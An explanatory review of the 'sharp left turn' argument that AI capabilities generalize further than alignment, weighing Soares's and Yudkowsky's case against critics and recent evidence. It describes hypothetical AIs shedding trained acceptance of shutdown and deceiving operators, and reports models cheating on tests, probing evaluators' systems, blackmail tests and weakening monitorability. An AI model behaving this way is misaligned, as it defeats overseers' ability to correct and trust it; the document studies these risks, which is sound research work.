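### Why goals would not keep up with capabilities

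The argument starts from the premise that a system learning to play games, write programs and schedule deliveries will do better at all of them if it forms accurate beliefs and plans ahead. Soares thinks a simple logical structure underlies these skills, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie countless facts about pooling and dividing apples. He concludes that many kinds of training push a system towards the same general way of thinking, and he compares this to an attractor well, a hollow that a ball rolls into from many starting points. A system need not reach the bottom to be dangerous, since people are far from perfectly rational and are still much more capable than chimpanzees.

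The well does not determine what the system is trying to achieve. Soares calls this a free parameter, meaning a quantity that the rest of the structure leaves open. The standard theory of rational choice has a parameter of this kind. In that theory, an ideal agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of:

P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

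Here P is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action, and U is how much the agent values that outcome. Experience corrects P, because an agent that keeps predicting sunshine on wet days will do badly at most things it attempts. But no observation of the weather can show that U is mistaken, and the formula works equally well whether the agent values paperclips or people.

Scoring a system's behaviour does more to correct its beliefs than to correct its goal, because many goals can produce the same behaviour in training. A false belief tends to cause errors in many situations, so training keeps correcting it. But a system with the wrong goal can score perfectly until it meets a situation where pursuing that goal leads it to do something the developers don't want.

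So far, this shows only that goals might not improve along with capabilities. Soares also expects instrumental convergence to break existing safeguards. If developers have trained an AI to let people switch it off, that habit conflicts with nearly everything else the AI has learned about getting things done. The better the AI reasons, the more likely it is to notice the conflict and drop the habit. Soares compares such habits to mistakes in arithmetic, which disappear as people master the subject.

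Like Yudkowsky's, Soares's main example is human evolution. Apes ate because they were hungry, not for the sake of their genes, which they could not reason about. People can reason about genes, but they did not start choosing meals on that basis. Soares observes that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not at all eager to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about offspring. He accepts that AI developers have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee the problem and adjust how they train their systems.

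### OpenMind and the strawberries

Soares illustrates the argument with a fictional team called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in many video games and simulations. The operators describe an objective in English, and simple training gets the systems to pursue it. The team also trains the systems to let characters designated as operators remove them from a game, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. The systems learn to answer moral questions as well as they answer any others, and the team concludes that alignment was easy.

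Then one system takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had trained it not to convince itself that bad situations were unlikely, and that correction still works well afterwards because wishful thinking gets in the way of almost any goal. The team had also trained it to accept shutdown, but that correction fails because avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal. The system now aims to avoid shutdown and will deceive the operators if that is useful. Tests before the turn might have shown both corrections working equally well.

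The example suggests a rough rule that a trained habit should survive if it helps the system get what it is after and fail if it gets in the way. By this rule, a system might stay honest only as long as it needed its operators' trust. The rule also explains why Soares is unimpressed by good behaviour before the turn. He expects AI systems to do better and better on various measures of alignment and this to create a false sense of security.

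The strawberry problem, which Soares takes from Yudkowsky, tests whether developers have overcome the difficulty. They must get an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical cell by cell though not necessarily molecule by molecule, and then do nothing else. Nobody knows how to copy a strawberry this precisely, so the AI has to be very capable. If it copies the strawberry instead of pursuing some other project, the developers have shown that they can direct it. If it then stops, they have shown that it is corrigible or that it understands extremely well what people mean by doing nothing.

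The task is deliberately trivial. Asking for two strawberries raises no moral question, so a team that failed could not blame the difficulty of defining human values. This fits Soares's view that aiming an AGI at any goal is harder than choosing the goal.

### Three ways the turn could break alignment

Victoria Krakovna, who works on AGI safety at DeepMind, thought the original essay was vague. In a January 2023 interview, *Victoria Krakovna on AGI Ruin, the Sharp Left Turn*, she says that members of her team interpreted it in different ways. She also says it pointed to human evolution without explaining how a turn would happen inside a machine-learning system. Soares and other writers have since described at least three possible mechanisms.

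The simplest is that a capable system keeps its old goals but gains new options. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review posted on LessWrong in January 2025, builds on this idea by attributing human progress to generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics without being given any new data. In the same way, people invented ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control, none of which existed in the conditions that shaped human drives. A learner of this kind creates its own distribution shift. Its methods of inquiry still work, because they work in any orderly world, but its old drives now lead to different results.

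Training could also replace the goals. A reviewer of *A central AI alignment problem* imagines a neural network trained by reward. At first it is a loose collection of habits that together roughly pursue some goals. A more unified agent would score better, so training pushes the network to become one. But the unified agent may store its goals in a different form, and nothing in training ensures that they match the goals the habits pursued. The reviewer complains that many readers miss this part of the argument, but also admits to not understanding the problem well.

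Soares emphasizes a third possibility, that many gains in capability will not come from training at all. In a follow-up essay on July 12, 2022, he argues with imaginary versions of several researchers and warns that he may be misrepresenting the real ones. The imaginary Vivek Hebbar suggests that every training step teaches an AI a little about how to be capable and a little about what to aim for, so with a perfect objective, developers could keep training until the system was both capable and aligned. Soares replies that much of modern human ability is in culture and textbooks, not in genes. He expects AI systems to pick up many abilities in a similar way, without becoming more aligned.

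These mechanisms call for different precautions. An AI that already had good goals would have a reason to protect them from replacement, so it might give developers some help. Protecting the goals would not help when the AI gained new options if those goals had matched the developers' wishes only in familiar situations. The third mechanism depends on how AI systems improve. If nearly all their gains came from steps that developers could score, developers would at least have a chance to correct the goals at each step.

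The online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a page on "before and after". A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* recommends it in a discussion of the difference between conditions where mistakes are survivable and conditions where they kill everyone. Another participant accepts that the conditions differ but doubts that this proves much, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The objection is partly right, because a change of conditions does not show that alignment will fail without a reason to expect it not to carry over. The argument about attractor wells and free parameters is meant to provide that reason.

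### Parts of the claim that could fail separately

Krakovna and several DeepMind colleagues broke the sharp left turn claim into parts in 2022. As Krakovna explains them in the interview, the parts are that capabilities go through a rapid transition, that existing alignment techniques stop working when that happens, and that people cannot intervene effectively.

She contrasts the rapid transition with gradual progress, in which each version of a system closely resembles the one before. But the team's written breakdown requires only that capabilities extend to many areas the system wasn't trained on. The change doesn't have to be fast or affect all capabilities at once. An AI might become brilliant at chemistry, for example, while remaining a mediocre judge of people. Soares uses the word "sharp" and describes capabilities leaping forward, but he summarizes his position only as the claim that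 capabilities will generalize further than alignment.

Alignment techniques could keep working even through a very fast transition, perhaps because they depend only on features that all capable systems share, or because an AI that already had good goals would manage to keep them. Techniques could also fail one after another during slow progress.

People might also intervene. Krakovna's examples include detecting an imminent turn and stopping the training run, agreeing on safety standards, and learning from warning shots (smaller failures that come first). Whether these would work depends on companies and governments as well as on AI, so the claim that people cannot intervene is close to item 4, where Yudkowsky argues that nobody can stop every developer. Someone could accept everything Soares says about goals and capabilities and still expect people to survive because developers would stop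 in time.

The disaster requires all three parts, so it can't be more likely than the least likely of them. But evidence against one part may have little bearing on another. A long record of smooth progress would count against a rapid transition, and somewhat against the claim that people cannot intervene, because they would have had more time to prepare. It would be weaker evidence that today's alignment techniques will work on far more capable systems. Soares says that a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his view, as could watching AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. He cannot specify those thresholds in advance but hopes he would recognize them.

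### A bottleneck, but not the whole problem

Soares describes the sharp left turn as one of the most central technical challenges, not as the single cause of all the danger. In the follow-up, he writes that solutions to it are "necessary but not sufficient", and he endorses work on various other real problems.

A team could solve the hard problem and still build an AI that kills everyone, as one of Soares's own examples shows. He considers an easier version of the strawberry problem, in which developers want an AI to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The AI does not have to be corrigible, and diamond is easier to define than a strawberry because it is carbon atoms in a regular lattice. Soares thinks researchers have basically no idea how to build such an AI. They could train a system to make diamond-like things in many environments, but he would expect it to pursue something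 else after the turn. He would regard a reliable diamond-maker as an enormous advance, but it would also be lethal, since people contain carbon.

He says that keeping an AI truthful through the turn would be just as large an advance, because it would show that developers could keep a highly capable system directed at something they had chosen. But he adds that they would still have to make it corrigible, "on pain of extinction".

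This helps explain what Soares means when he places the sharp left turn slightly "upstream" of directing an AI and of making it corrigible. OpenMind believed it had solved both problems, but a single event undid both solutions. Any real solution to either problem has to survive the turn, so the turn is a bottleneck. But it isn't necessarily the source of either problem, because without it developers could still train a system on the wrong objective, or fail to work out what accepting shutdown should mean for an agent with goals.

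A full solution to directing a highly capable AI at a chosen objective would include a solution to the sharp left turn, because it would have to keep the AI on that objective through the turn. The reverse is less clear, since a method that only preserved an AI's existing goal would not help developers choose a goal or install it. Soares tends to use a broader version of the hard problem, which includes both getting an AI to pursue a chosen goal and keeping it on that goal. Much of the disagreement about how central his problem is could come from readers using the narrower version, which includes only keeping the AI on its goal.

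Even the bottleneck claim has exceptions. Soares qualifies his claim about every viable plan with "probably", and he grants that sufficiently good global coordination would be a way to win. He also describes a plan to use many narrow AI services instead of one general system as an attempt to route around the problem. He expects these alternatives to fail, but they show that the turn is a bottleneck only for plans in which somebody runs an AI that has taken it. The turn also may not be the only bottleneck. In a reply that Soares reprints and says he likes, Bensinger names interpretability as the field's big bottleneck, and a plan may have to get past both.

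A problem can also be a bottleneck without being especially hard. Soares strongly denies that he considers alignment extraordinarily difficult technically. He compares it to mastering an ordinary scientific field, and says he is pessimistic mainly because almost nobody is working on the hardest parts.

### What the argument explains on Yudkowsky's list

If the sharp left turn were the core of the list, it would account for most of the 27 technical items. The table sorts them using the narrower version of the claim, that a system's alignment fails to carry over when its capabilities do. An item is under "makes worse" if the problem would exist without the turn but a large gain in capabilities would make it worse. Several placements are debatable.

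| Effect of the argument | Items | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| States the same claim | 21, 22 | Capabilities generalize further than alignment |
| Explains most of the item | 12, 13, 15, 16 | Patches that break, problems that appear late, many failures at once, goals that differ from the training objective |
| Explains part of it | 10, 14, 19, 23, 24, 31 | The leap to dangerous conditions, takeover as a real option, aiming at things in the world, corrigibility, deception |
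| Makes the problem worse | 17, 20, 25, 27, 28, 29, 33, 36 | Verifying goals, human error, interpretability, checking plans, boxing |
| Leaves it as it was | 11, 18, 26, 30, 32, 34, 35 | Costly trials, flawed rewards, racing, pivotal acts, imitation, AIs that cooperate with each other |

The argument best explains the items about timing. A patch could work for years and then break (item 12) because a restraint may last only until the system can recognize how it hinders its goals. The argument also explains why some problems would be missing from weaker systems (item 13), as shutdown avoidance was at OpenMind, and why unrelated safeguards could fail together (item 15), since a system has the same instrumental reasons to get around all of them. Item 16 depends less on timing. If no attractor pulls a system's goal towards the training objective, even hard training on a good objective may leave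 the system pursuing something else.

The argument only partly covers corrigibility. It explains why trained willingness to shut down could seem reliable and then fail, which is half of item 23. It doesn't explain why MIRI failed to find a formula for such an agent, because the researchers weren't training anything, so nothing failed to generalize. Nor does it explain the incentive to resist shutdown, which Soares assumes in order to show that restraints will break. In item 24, his argument applies to the corrigible AGI but not to the sovereign, whose builders have the additional problem that human values are complicated.

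The sharp left turn also covers only part of items 10 and 14. For item 10, Soares gives a reason to expect alignment to fail when a system moves from safe conditions to dangerous ones, but the need for that move comes from item 3. A system that had been hostile all along, as in item 14, could attack without any change in its goals or alignment.

Interpretability is the clearest example of a problem the turn would make worse. Soares imagines someone scanning the brains of animals throughout their evolution. The scans reveal much of what the animals see, and the method works as far as the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the tools that decoded its vision are of little use for decoding its thoughts about topology. An AI's concepts might become unreadable just as suddenly. But Yudkowsky wrote item 25 about the systems of 2022, which nobody could read even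 though no such turn had happened, so researchers would have had plenty to do even if AI had stopped improving that year.

Raters similarly make mistakes when judging any system, but they would presumably make more in fields where the AI knew far more than they did. A more capable system would also be better at finding the mistakes that earn it a high score. For the same reasons, its plans would be harder to check.

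A solution to the sharp left turn would make some of these problems less urgent. People who knew that an AI had stayed aligned would have much less need to read its thoughts or check each of its plans. But to know this, they would need either reliable tools for looking inside the AI or a very well-tested theory of why the solution worked, because an AI that behaved well might still be deceiving them (item 31).

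Flawed rewards, the subject of item 18, are largely a separate problem from the sharp left turn. In his exchange with the imaginary Hebbar, Soares supposes that developers have a perfect objective and argues that the turn would still defeat them. Now suppose instead that a system's goal carries over perfectly, but the goal is to receive a high reward from its human raters. After the turn, the system still pursues that goal and can now deceive or replace the raters. A method that kept its goal fixed would only make this outcome more reliable. Solving one problem would therefore not solve the other. Item 20 is also partly separate, because a system that had learned its raters' errors would carry them through the turn.

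The 16 strategic items are mostly premises or background for Soares's argument. He needs something like items 1 and 2 for a sharp left turn to threaten everyone, and items 3 and 4 for people to have no chance to recover. Soares adds that people will probably have to master general intelligence before they get much practice with it, since they seem likely to kill themselves by accident within a few years of building AGI. He says this makes the problem trickier but would not by itself destroy his hope.

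## Does alignment really generalize less far than capabilities?

Soares supports his claim with a theory about attractor wells and free parameters, and with the example of human evolution. The theory gives a reason to expect alignment to fall behind capabilities, but it doesn't establish how far behind or whether developers could close the gap. So both sides argue at length about human evolution, the only known case of an optimizing process that produced general intelligence.

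### What human evolution shows

Yudkowsky's example of contraception shows a gap between what people want and inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes through its own offspring and through relatives who share those genes. Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety and the brain, adds in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that if people explicitly wanted genetic fitness, men would bid their life savings for the chance to donate sperm.

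Soares concludes from this history that human abilities rose very quickly and that human goals did not follow. On abilities, he notes that people with machines can now fly faster, higher and with more cargo than any other species. Either conclusion could apply to AI without the other.

As Byrnes summarizes them, Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace argue that natural selection did not fail, since people have not gone extinct, most still want children despite low birth rates, and their descendants may settle the universe. Yudkowsky would count alignment as solved if anyone at all survived, so it might be good enough if AI systems drifted from their developers' wishes only as far as people have drifted from genetic fitness. But people are still inventing the technology that causes their drift, so nobody knows how far it will go.

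Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects both of Soares's lessons. On speed, he observes that most animals learn a great deal during their lives and lose it all when they die, so a species can keep new information only through slow changes in its genes. Human culture removed this limit. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one in the same period. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns reaches the next, culture gains information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. On this account, human abilities leapt because culture preserved a vast amount of learning that had previously been lost, and individual brains could have been improving smoothly all along.

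AI developers do not waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into one large model instead of spreading it over millions of small ones and deleting each one. Pope argues that for AI capabilities to leap as human capabilities did, and for the same reason, a developer would have to build a learner inside the training process, give it roughly a billion times more optimization than the process that built it, and let it run without supervision.

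Pope also rejects the lesson about goals. Everyone learns from birth, so in his view a modern person is a new system learning from new data, rather than, as people often describe it, a system that trained on the savannah and then moved to the city. Two systems with different training would be expected to have different goals, so comparing modern humans with their ancestors is little help in predicting how one trained system will behave in a new setting.

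Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, answers with a counterfactual. Suppose civilization had taken millions of years to develop, with steady gains in ability, and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. That would be somewhat reassuring about AI, so the history we actually have should be somewhat worrying. In terms of probability, the history multiplies the odds that alignment generalizes poorly in AI by:

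P(history | alignment generalizes poorly in AI) / P(history | alignment generalizes well in AI)

Mowshowitz is right that this ratio is probably not exactly one, so "no evidence" is too strong. But if wasted learning explains the human leap, we would expect much the same history whether or not AI alignment generalizes well, so the ratio is close to one. Pope's explanation therefore makes human evolution weak evidence about the speed of AI progress.

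AI progress could still be fast for other reasons. Pope notes that AI systems may contribute to AI research and gather their own training data, but he expects both effects to be milder than the human leap and to leave time for experiments. Mowshowitz doubts this, because many fast copies of a human-level researcher could speed up research by orders of magnitude. A commenter on Pope's essay points out that human abilities leapt a second time, with farming and complex societies, long after culture began, so the end of wasted learning may not be the whole explanation.

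Pope's point about goals seems less reassuring than he intends. If people's goals depend heavily on what they happen to learn from, each new AI model's goals may too, and developers keep changing the data and methods. Mowshowitz adds that natural selection still restrains culture, as when celibate religious communities limited their own size. It restrained culture better when culture changed slowly. That suggests an overseer loses control when the thing it oversees changes much faster than it can respond, which could also happen to AI developers.

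### Breeding as an alternative analogy

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich say the most important difference between biological evolution and AI development is that AI developers, like animal breeders, select with a result in mind. Christiano makes a similar point in his reply to Yudkowsky's list. He thinks that people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely show both traits across the whole range of current human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly people kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only far beyond current human abilities.

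In Christiano's analogy, breeding would eventually fail, but late enough that AI systems could already have done a great deal of alignment research, as he expects them to. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the failure to come before AI can help much.

Dogs are the obvious real example. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a LessWrong essay, notes that, compared with wolves, dogs have stronger hormonal responses to human faces, smaller adrenal glands, and lower levels of stress hormones. Many breeds very rarely attack people unprompted, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression. The essay also warns that a superintelligent dog might replace humanity with better owners who never tire of playing with it.

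The same essay gives reasons to expect AI training to work better than breeding. A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, while gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, adjusts every number in the network a little after each batch of examples. A network can also learn complicated concepts, such as human welfare, that no dog's genes encode. The essay concedes that a model can have such a concept without caring about it, but argues that further training can make the model care. For example, developers have trained models to recognize a user's irrational belief and gently question it. Models sometimes endorse the belief instead, which the essay blames on developers who reward them for being pleasant to talk to.

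A member of MIRI's staff, speaking only for himself, has answered the breeding analogy with the example of tigers. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green. Selection controlled how tigers looked to deer but left how they looked to other animals free to vary. Developers likewise shape only the behaviour they know how to measure. A dog breeder at least starts with an animal whose main traits are familiar, while an AI could vary in ways nobody has thought to check.

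Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent differs from natural selection, but think the differences make matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page of the online supplement to their book, they point out that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. Our ancestors needed to look like good friends, but the genome had no room for a complete guide to faking it, so a few genes for real friendship were a simpler solution. A model can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so gradient descent depends much less on that shortcut. The model can learn to predict what a loyal friend would say without becoming one, just as it can predict a drunk person's words without getting drunk.

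Both sides cite the same property of gradient descent, its capacity to store a lot of detail in a model. This lets developers teach a model what they want, but it also lets the model learn to produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Evolution and breeding can't show which effect is stronger in AI, because neither works on a system that can store as much detail, so we have to look at what training rewards.

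### Judging well and acting well

Some writers think alignment generalizes further than capabilities. *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (Beren Millidge, 2024) starts from a passing remark in a technical paper that a reward model usually generalizes better than the system it trains. A reward model is a program that learns to score outputs as people would, so that developers can use the scores to train a larger system. It is often a small addition to a large language model, and Millidge takes this to suggest that judging outcomes is easier than achieving them.

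He also argues that judging outcomes is easier than achieving them. Checking a mathematical proof is generally easier than finding one, and people can tell whether an imagined situation would be good long before they know how to bring it about. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, but are bad at getting it. Few human problems arise because someone mistakes a terrible outcome for a good one. He adds that an AI can be cautious about values in a way it can't be about skills. If it is unsure whether an outcome is good, it can assume the outcome is bad and avoid it, but an engineer who assumes that every unfamiliar bridge design will collapse can't build a new kind of bridge.

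Byrnes illustrates the position with his own case. He doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is against making one. His preferences already cover things far beyond his abilities, and the same might be true of an AI that had learned human preferences.

These are good reasons to expect AI systems to understand human values. Soares doesn't dispute that, but learning what somebody wants is a capability, and his claim is about what the system goes on to pursue. That is why a model's good answers to moral questions don't reassure him. He compares the situation to chimpanzees, which follow human cues more easily than squirrels do. He sees no reason to expect that, if someone made both animals much cleverer and taught them about genetic fitness, the chimpanzees would be more willing to give up their hunger and eat only for the sake of their genes.

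Even Christiano agrees with part of this. He thinks AI systems will learn the consequences of their actions more robustly than they will learn a habit such as being nice. He expects a system trained on examples of what a kind person would do to predict the process that produced the examples rather than become kind.

Developers could try to close the gap between judgement and action by having the system act on its own good judgement, which is roughly what training with a reward model does. Millidge acknowledges that a powerful system optimizing directly against a much weaker reward model may find bad outputs that score well. He also says he does not fully understand how to instil values in an agent that acts partly from habit and partly from planning. His thesis is therefore well supported for judgement, but he leaves open the step from judgement to action, where Soares expects the failure.

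*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the AI company Goodfire, illustrates Soares's point that experience corrects beliefs but not goals. Suppose a model wrongly learned that the answers to problems with logarithms nearly always start with the digit 2. When it later models a suspension bridge in a storm, the results come out wrong, and it can trace the error to this belief and stop relying on it. Suppose instead that the model learned to be nice but also to make people dependent on it, because that earned slightly higher scores. It may notice this second goal, but whether it drops it depends on its other goals, because a wrong goal doesn't make its predictions fail.

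The essay also argues that training can select the wrong values before the system meets any new situation. An AI with human-like empathy might sometimes stop to wonder whether solving ten million calculus problems was a good use of its time, so it would score lower than an AI with some stranger goal that never made it pause. The essay uses this example to answer the hope that neural networks will learn the intended goal because it is simple and they favour simple solutions. It argues that simplicity alone won't make training choose the intended goal, because that goal often does not produce the best score.

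The argument about self-correction is correct but incomplete, because people can punish bad values if they notice them and are still able to act. The essay itself says that mismatches will tend to persist if supervision ends or someone subverts it. While supervision continues, it provides an outside check on an AI's values, though a less reliable one than experience provides on its beliefs.

### How much supervision an AI has

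Byrnes reconciles the two theses along these lines. He replaces natural selection with a fictional designer called Ev, who builds people 100,000 years ago. Ev chooses their drives carefully, giving them hunger, a dislike of pain and a taste for exploration, and tests them in Africa. She then leaves and returns in 2025 to find people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and satisfying their taste for exploration with video games on the sofa.

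Ev is a better stand-in for an AI developer than natural selection because she chooses what to reward, which answers much of Pope's complaint. People still surprise her because they keep inventing things when she isn't there to respond. Byrnes therefore thinks the pessimists' thesis fits an AI that keeps learning and inventing on its own, while the optimists' thesis fits one that works closely with people who can give feedback on each new option as it appears.

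One way he considers to stay in the safer situation is to keep people involved in every discovery, as they mostly were when he wrote in January 2025. He expects developers to build more independent systems anyway. He also thinks some plans for automated alignment research are inconsistent, because they assume that AI will make research ten times faster while remaining a tool that needs a person to judge and build on its ideas.

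Alternatively, an independent AI might be inventive only about the problem it was given, and never rethink its own motives. Byrnes finds this neither safe by default nor hopeless. Developers might also give an AI an explicit goal, which Ev never did with genetic fitness. That goal would have to last through any number of new ideas, and no historical example shows whether it could. Finally, developers could build AIs with human-like social drives and accept whatever they come to want, much as people accept that their grandchildren will have their own opinions. Byrnes leans towards pessimism about all this but isn't confident.

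He also thinks the optimists' thesis has a limit even where it holds. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses, and he thinks the risk of disaster outweighs any benefit. An AI that faithfully followed those governments' preferences would help with the research. To try to talk them out of it, the AI would need some other source of good judgement, which the thesis doesn't provide.

His reconciliation turns an argument about evolution into a question about how people will use AI. It also makes the answer a matter of degree, since a system can work alone for a minute or for a year. Byrnes thought that the public models of January 2025 had almost none of the open-ended learning he had in mind, and he noted, half-joking, that no AI had yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own. AI systems have since proved several. But programs can check mathematical proofs perfectly,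 whereas Byrnes was mainly concerned with subjects such as law, strategy and philosophy, where a learner has to judge its own ideas.

### Evidence from recent systems

Capabilities have grown fast. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched a reasoning test called *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). People could solve all of its environments, but the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A single test can exaggerate the speed of progress, because scores may jump when models acquire one missing skill. But the UK government's AI Security Institute had already described "an extraordinary pace of development" in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, after two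 years of research on more than 30 leading systems.

It is harder to say whether alignment has kept pace. One encouraging figure comes from AISI, which tests successive models for universal jailbreaks, or general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the time testers needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

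This shows that developers can strengthen protection while models become more capable, at least for a while. But it measures the effort an attacker needs, and some of the protection may come from separate filters instead of the model's own goals. Jailbreaks are also a small example of restraint failing while ability survives, since a jailbroken model usually remains competent. They differ from the sharp left turn because a person has to search for the right input, whereas Soares expects the system's own growth to cause the failure.

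AISI has also recorded models cheating on its tests. In one case, staff had misconfigured a test of hacking skills so that it was impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. It did no damage and leaked nothing. The model's skills clearly carried over to a strategy nobody had planned for. But this isn't clear evidence that alignment failed to carry over, because the model may never have learned to respect the limits of a test.

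*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026) bears more directly on the question because its experiment varied the distance from training. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One trained on about 230,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which AIs chose to behave well. Another trained on as many documents in which AIs chose to behave badly, and the third skipped this stage. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training, and ended up about equally capable.

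On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the version trained on those about well-behaved AIs did best and the version trained on those about badly behaved AIs did worst. In more varied conversations, these two versions scored similarly on all but two tests. On one of the two, a benchmark of concern for human well-being, the version trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better. In tests where the models acted as agents, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

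The effect of this alignment training weakened on tests further from the training, as pessimists would expect, though the training was mild and a stronger form might have generalized further. Scores on nearly all the conversation tests also rose during the later training on mathematics and coding, which didn't aim at alignment. This fits the pessimists' view less well, because scores should have fallen if capabilities generally grew at the expense of good behaviour. The exception was a test of whether the model would blackmail someone who threatened to replace it, which is the test closest to the conflict over shutdown in Soares's argument.

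None of this evidence compares alignment and capabilities on a common scale. The jailbreak figure measures time, the cheating case is one event, and OpenAI's experiment measured how alignment scores, but not capabilities, changed with distance. These results count against two extreme views, that safeguards always weaken as models improve and that good behaviour spreads by itself to every new setting. They fit many views in between, including those of Soares and Christiano.

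### What would count as evidence

A direct test would measure what share of its competence and what share of its good behaviour a system keeps as it moves further from its training. In these terms, Soares claims that a sufficiently capable system far from its training keeps much less of its good behaviour than of its competence. Nobody has an agreed way to measure that distance, but a more serious problem is that a share high enough for competence can be far too low for safety. A system that keeps 95 percent of its competence is still impressive, but if it declines only 95 percent of its opportunities to seize power, it is extremely dangerous. Alignment could therefore generalize further than capabilities, as Millidge expects, and still not far enough for anyone to survive.

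The rules of probability also limit what either side can claim. If a good result would not make Soares less confident, a bad result on the same test should not make him more confident, because his confidence before the test has to be an average of what it would be after each result. He follows this rule when he calls success on moral questions weak evidence "either way". By the same rule, a pessimist who dismisses the 40-fold improvement in safeguards because it comes from systems before the turn should be equally unmoved by a model that cheats on a test. The rule also applies to optimists who explain away the cheating.

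Pope proposes a test that researchers could run now. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and suggests picking one of each at random and measuring whether the advance makes the technique less effective. He expects some interference, which ordinary engineering could fix, except for methods that depend on a model's internal structure. Those include much of interpretability, and a new design may require new tools. The test would be informative about routine progress, since most of the advances he lists are better ways to build or train a model, such as more efficient arithmetic. It would be less informative about Soares's worry, which is that a model will start to reason well about everything. Pope also thinks that AIs refining their own training data would be riskier than changes in design, because models get their values mostly from data.

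Byrnes's account suggests a more direct test of the disagreement. Researchers could take two copies of a well-behaved system and let one learn and invent on its own for a long time, while people reviewed the other's discoveries and corrected it. They would then offer both copies the same choices, including options new to both. If only the unsupervised copy's aims had changed, Byrnes would look right. If neither copy's aims had changed despite a large gain in ability, that should count against Soares.

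He would have to agree beforehand on how large a gain was enough, and he has said he can't yet specify such thresholds. When a commenter on *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* took comfort from gradual progress, Byrnes replied that observing models from before the turn could not settle the matter. That reply is reasonable for systems that do not learn on their own, but it weakens with each system that does.

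The test also gets harder to interpret as systems improve. OpenAI's researchers warn that a model may behave well because it recognizes that it is being evaluated, and a more capable model would presumably recognize this more often. People would then need another way to tell what the system was doing. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models' written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring.

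## What other single cores have been proposed, and do they agree?

The sharp left turn is one of several problems proposed as the core difficulty of alignment. In 2022 a group in SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, wanted to spend their project on the hardest part of alignment. To decide which part that was, they debated it in a shared document, making a case for each candidate in turn. They had about a dozen candidates: outer alignment and inner alignment as wholes, eight narrower problems within them, and two that fitted neither, one of which was the sharp left turn.

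Some of the candidates concerned the link between what developers specify and what they want. The pointers problem is that nobody knows how to direct an AI reliably at anything in the world, even something as easy to define as diamond. Goodharting is a concern because developers will probably have to train on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they value. A proxy usually tracks what they value until someone optimizes for it too hard, as when a school improves its exam results by expelling weak pupils. Ontology identification is the problem of translating between human concepts and the AI's own, which may be very different and may change as it learns.

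The group gave a more detailed mechanism for deception. Training improves both a system's knowledge of the world and its values, with diminishing returns on each, so the two have to improve together. The system will therefore probably work out that it is in training before its values are quite right. From then on it can behave well just to get released, and training has no visible errors to correct.

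The group settled on distribution shift. They thought it explained why a learned goal that differs from the training objective is dangerous and why translating concepts matters, and it fitted well with the sharp left turn. They had first described it as the difficulty of getting an AI's values to carry over to new environments when developers can test only a limited sample of situations. Their final version was the broader problem of pointing an AI at the right goal or concepts, either in unfamiliar situations or under extreme optimization. They chose distribution shift partly because this broader version also covers two competing proposals, the pointers problem and Goodharting.

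One reader objected that this can't succeed once and for all, because every concept breaks down somewhere. Developers would therefore need to track the situations in which they can trust a system and keep it within them. If the reader is right, they could expand the range of those situations gradually, which makes even this core look fairly separable.

### Competence before correction

*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* makes a more specific proposal. It first argues that alignment is possible in principle, because a machine could scan a person's brain and run the scan as software. If the software can also run so fast that the outside world almost stops while it thinks, it will be smarter than the original person and still have her preferences. But brain scanning is apparently decades behind AI, so developers will instead have to build a machine that quickly learns to share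 a person's preferences without damaging those preferences.

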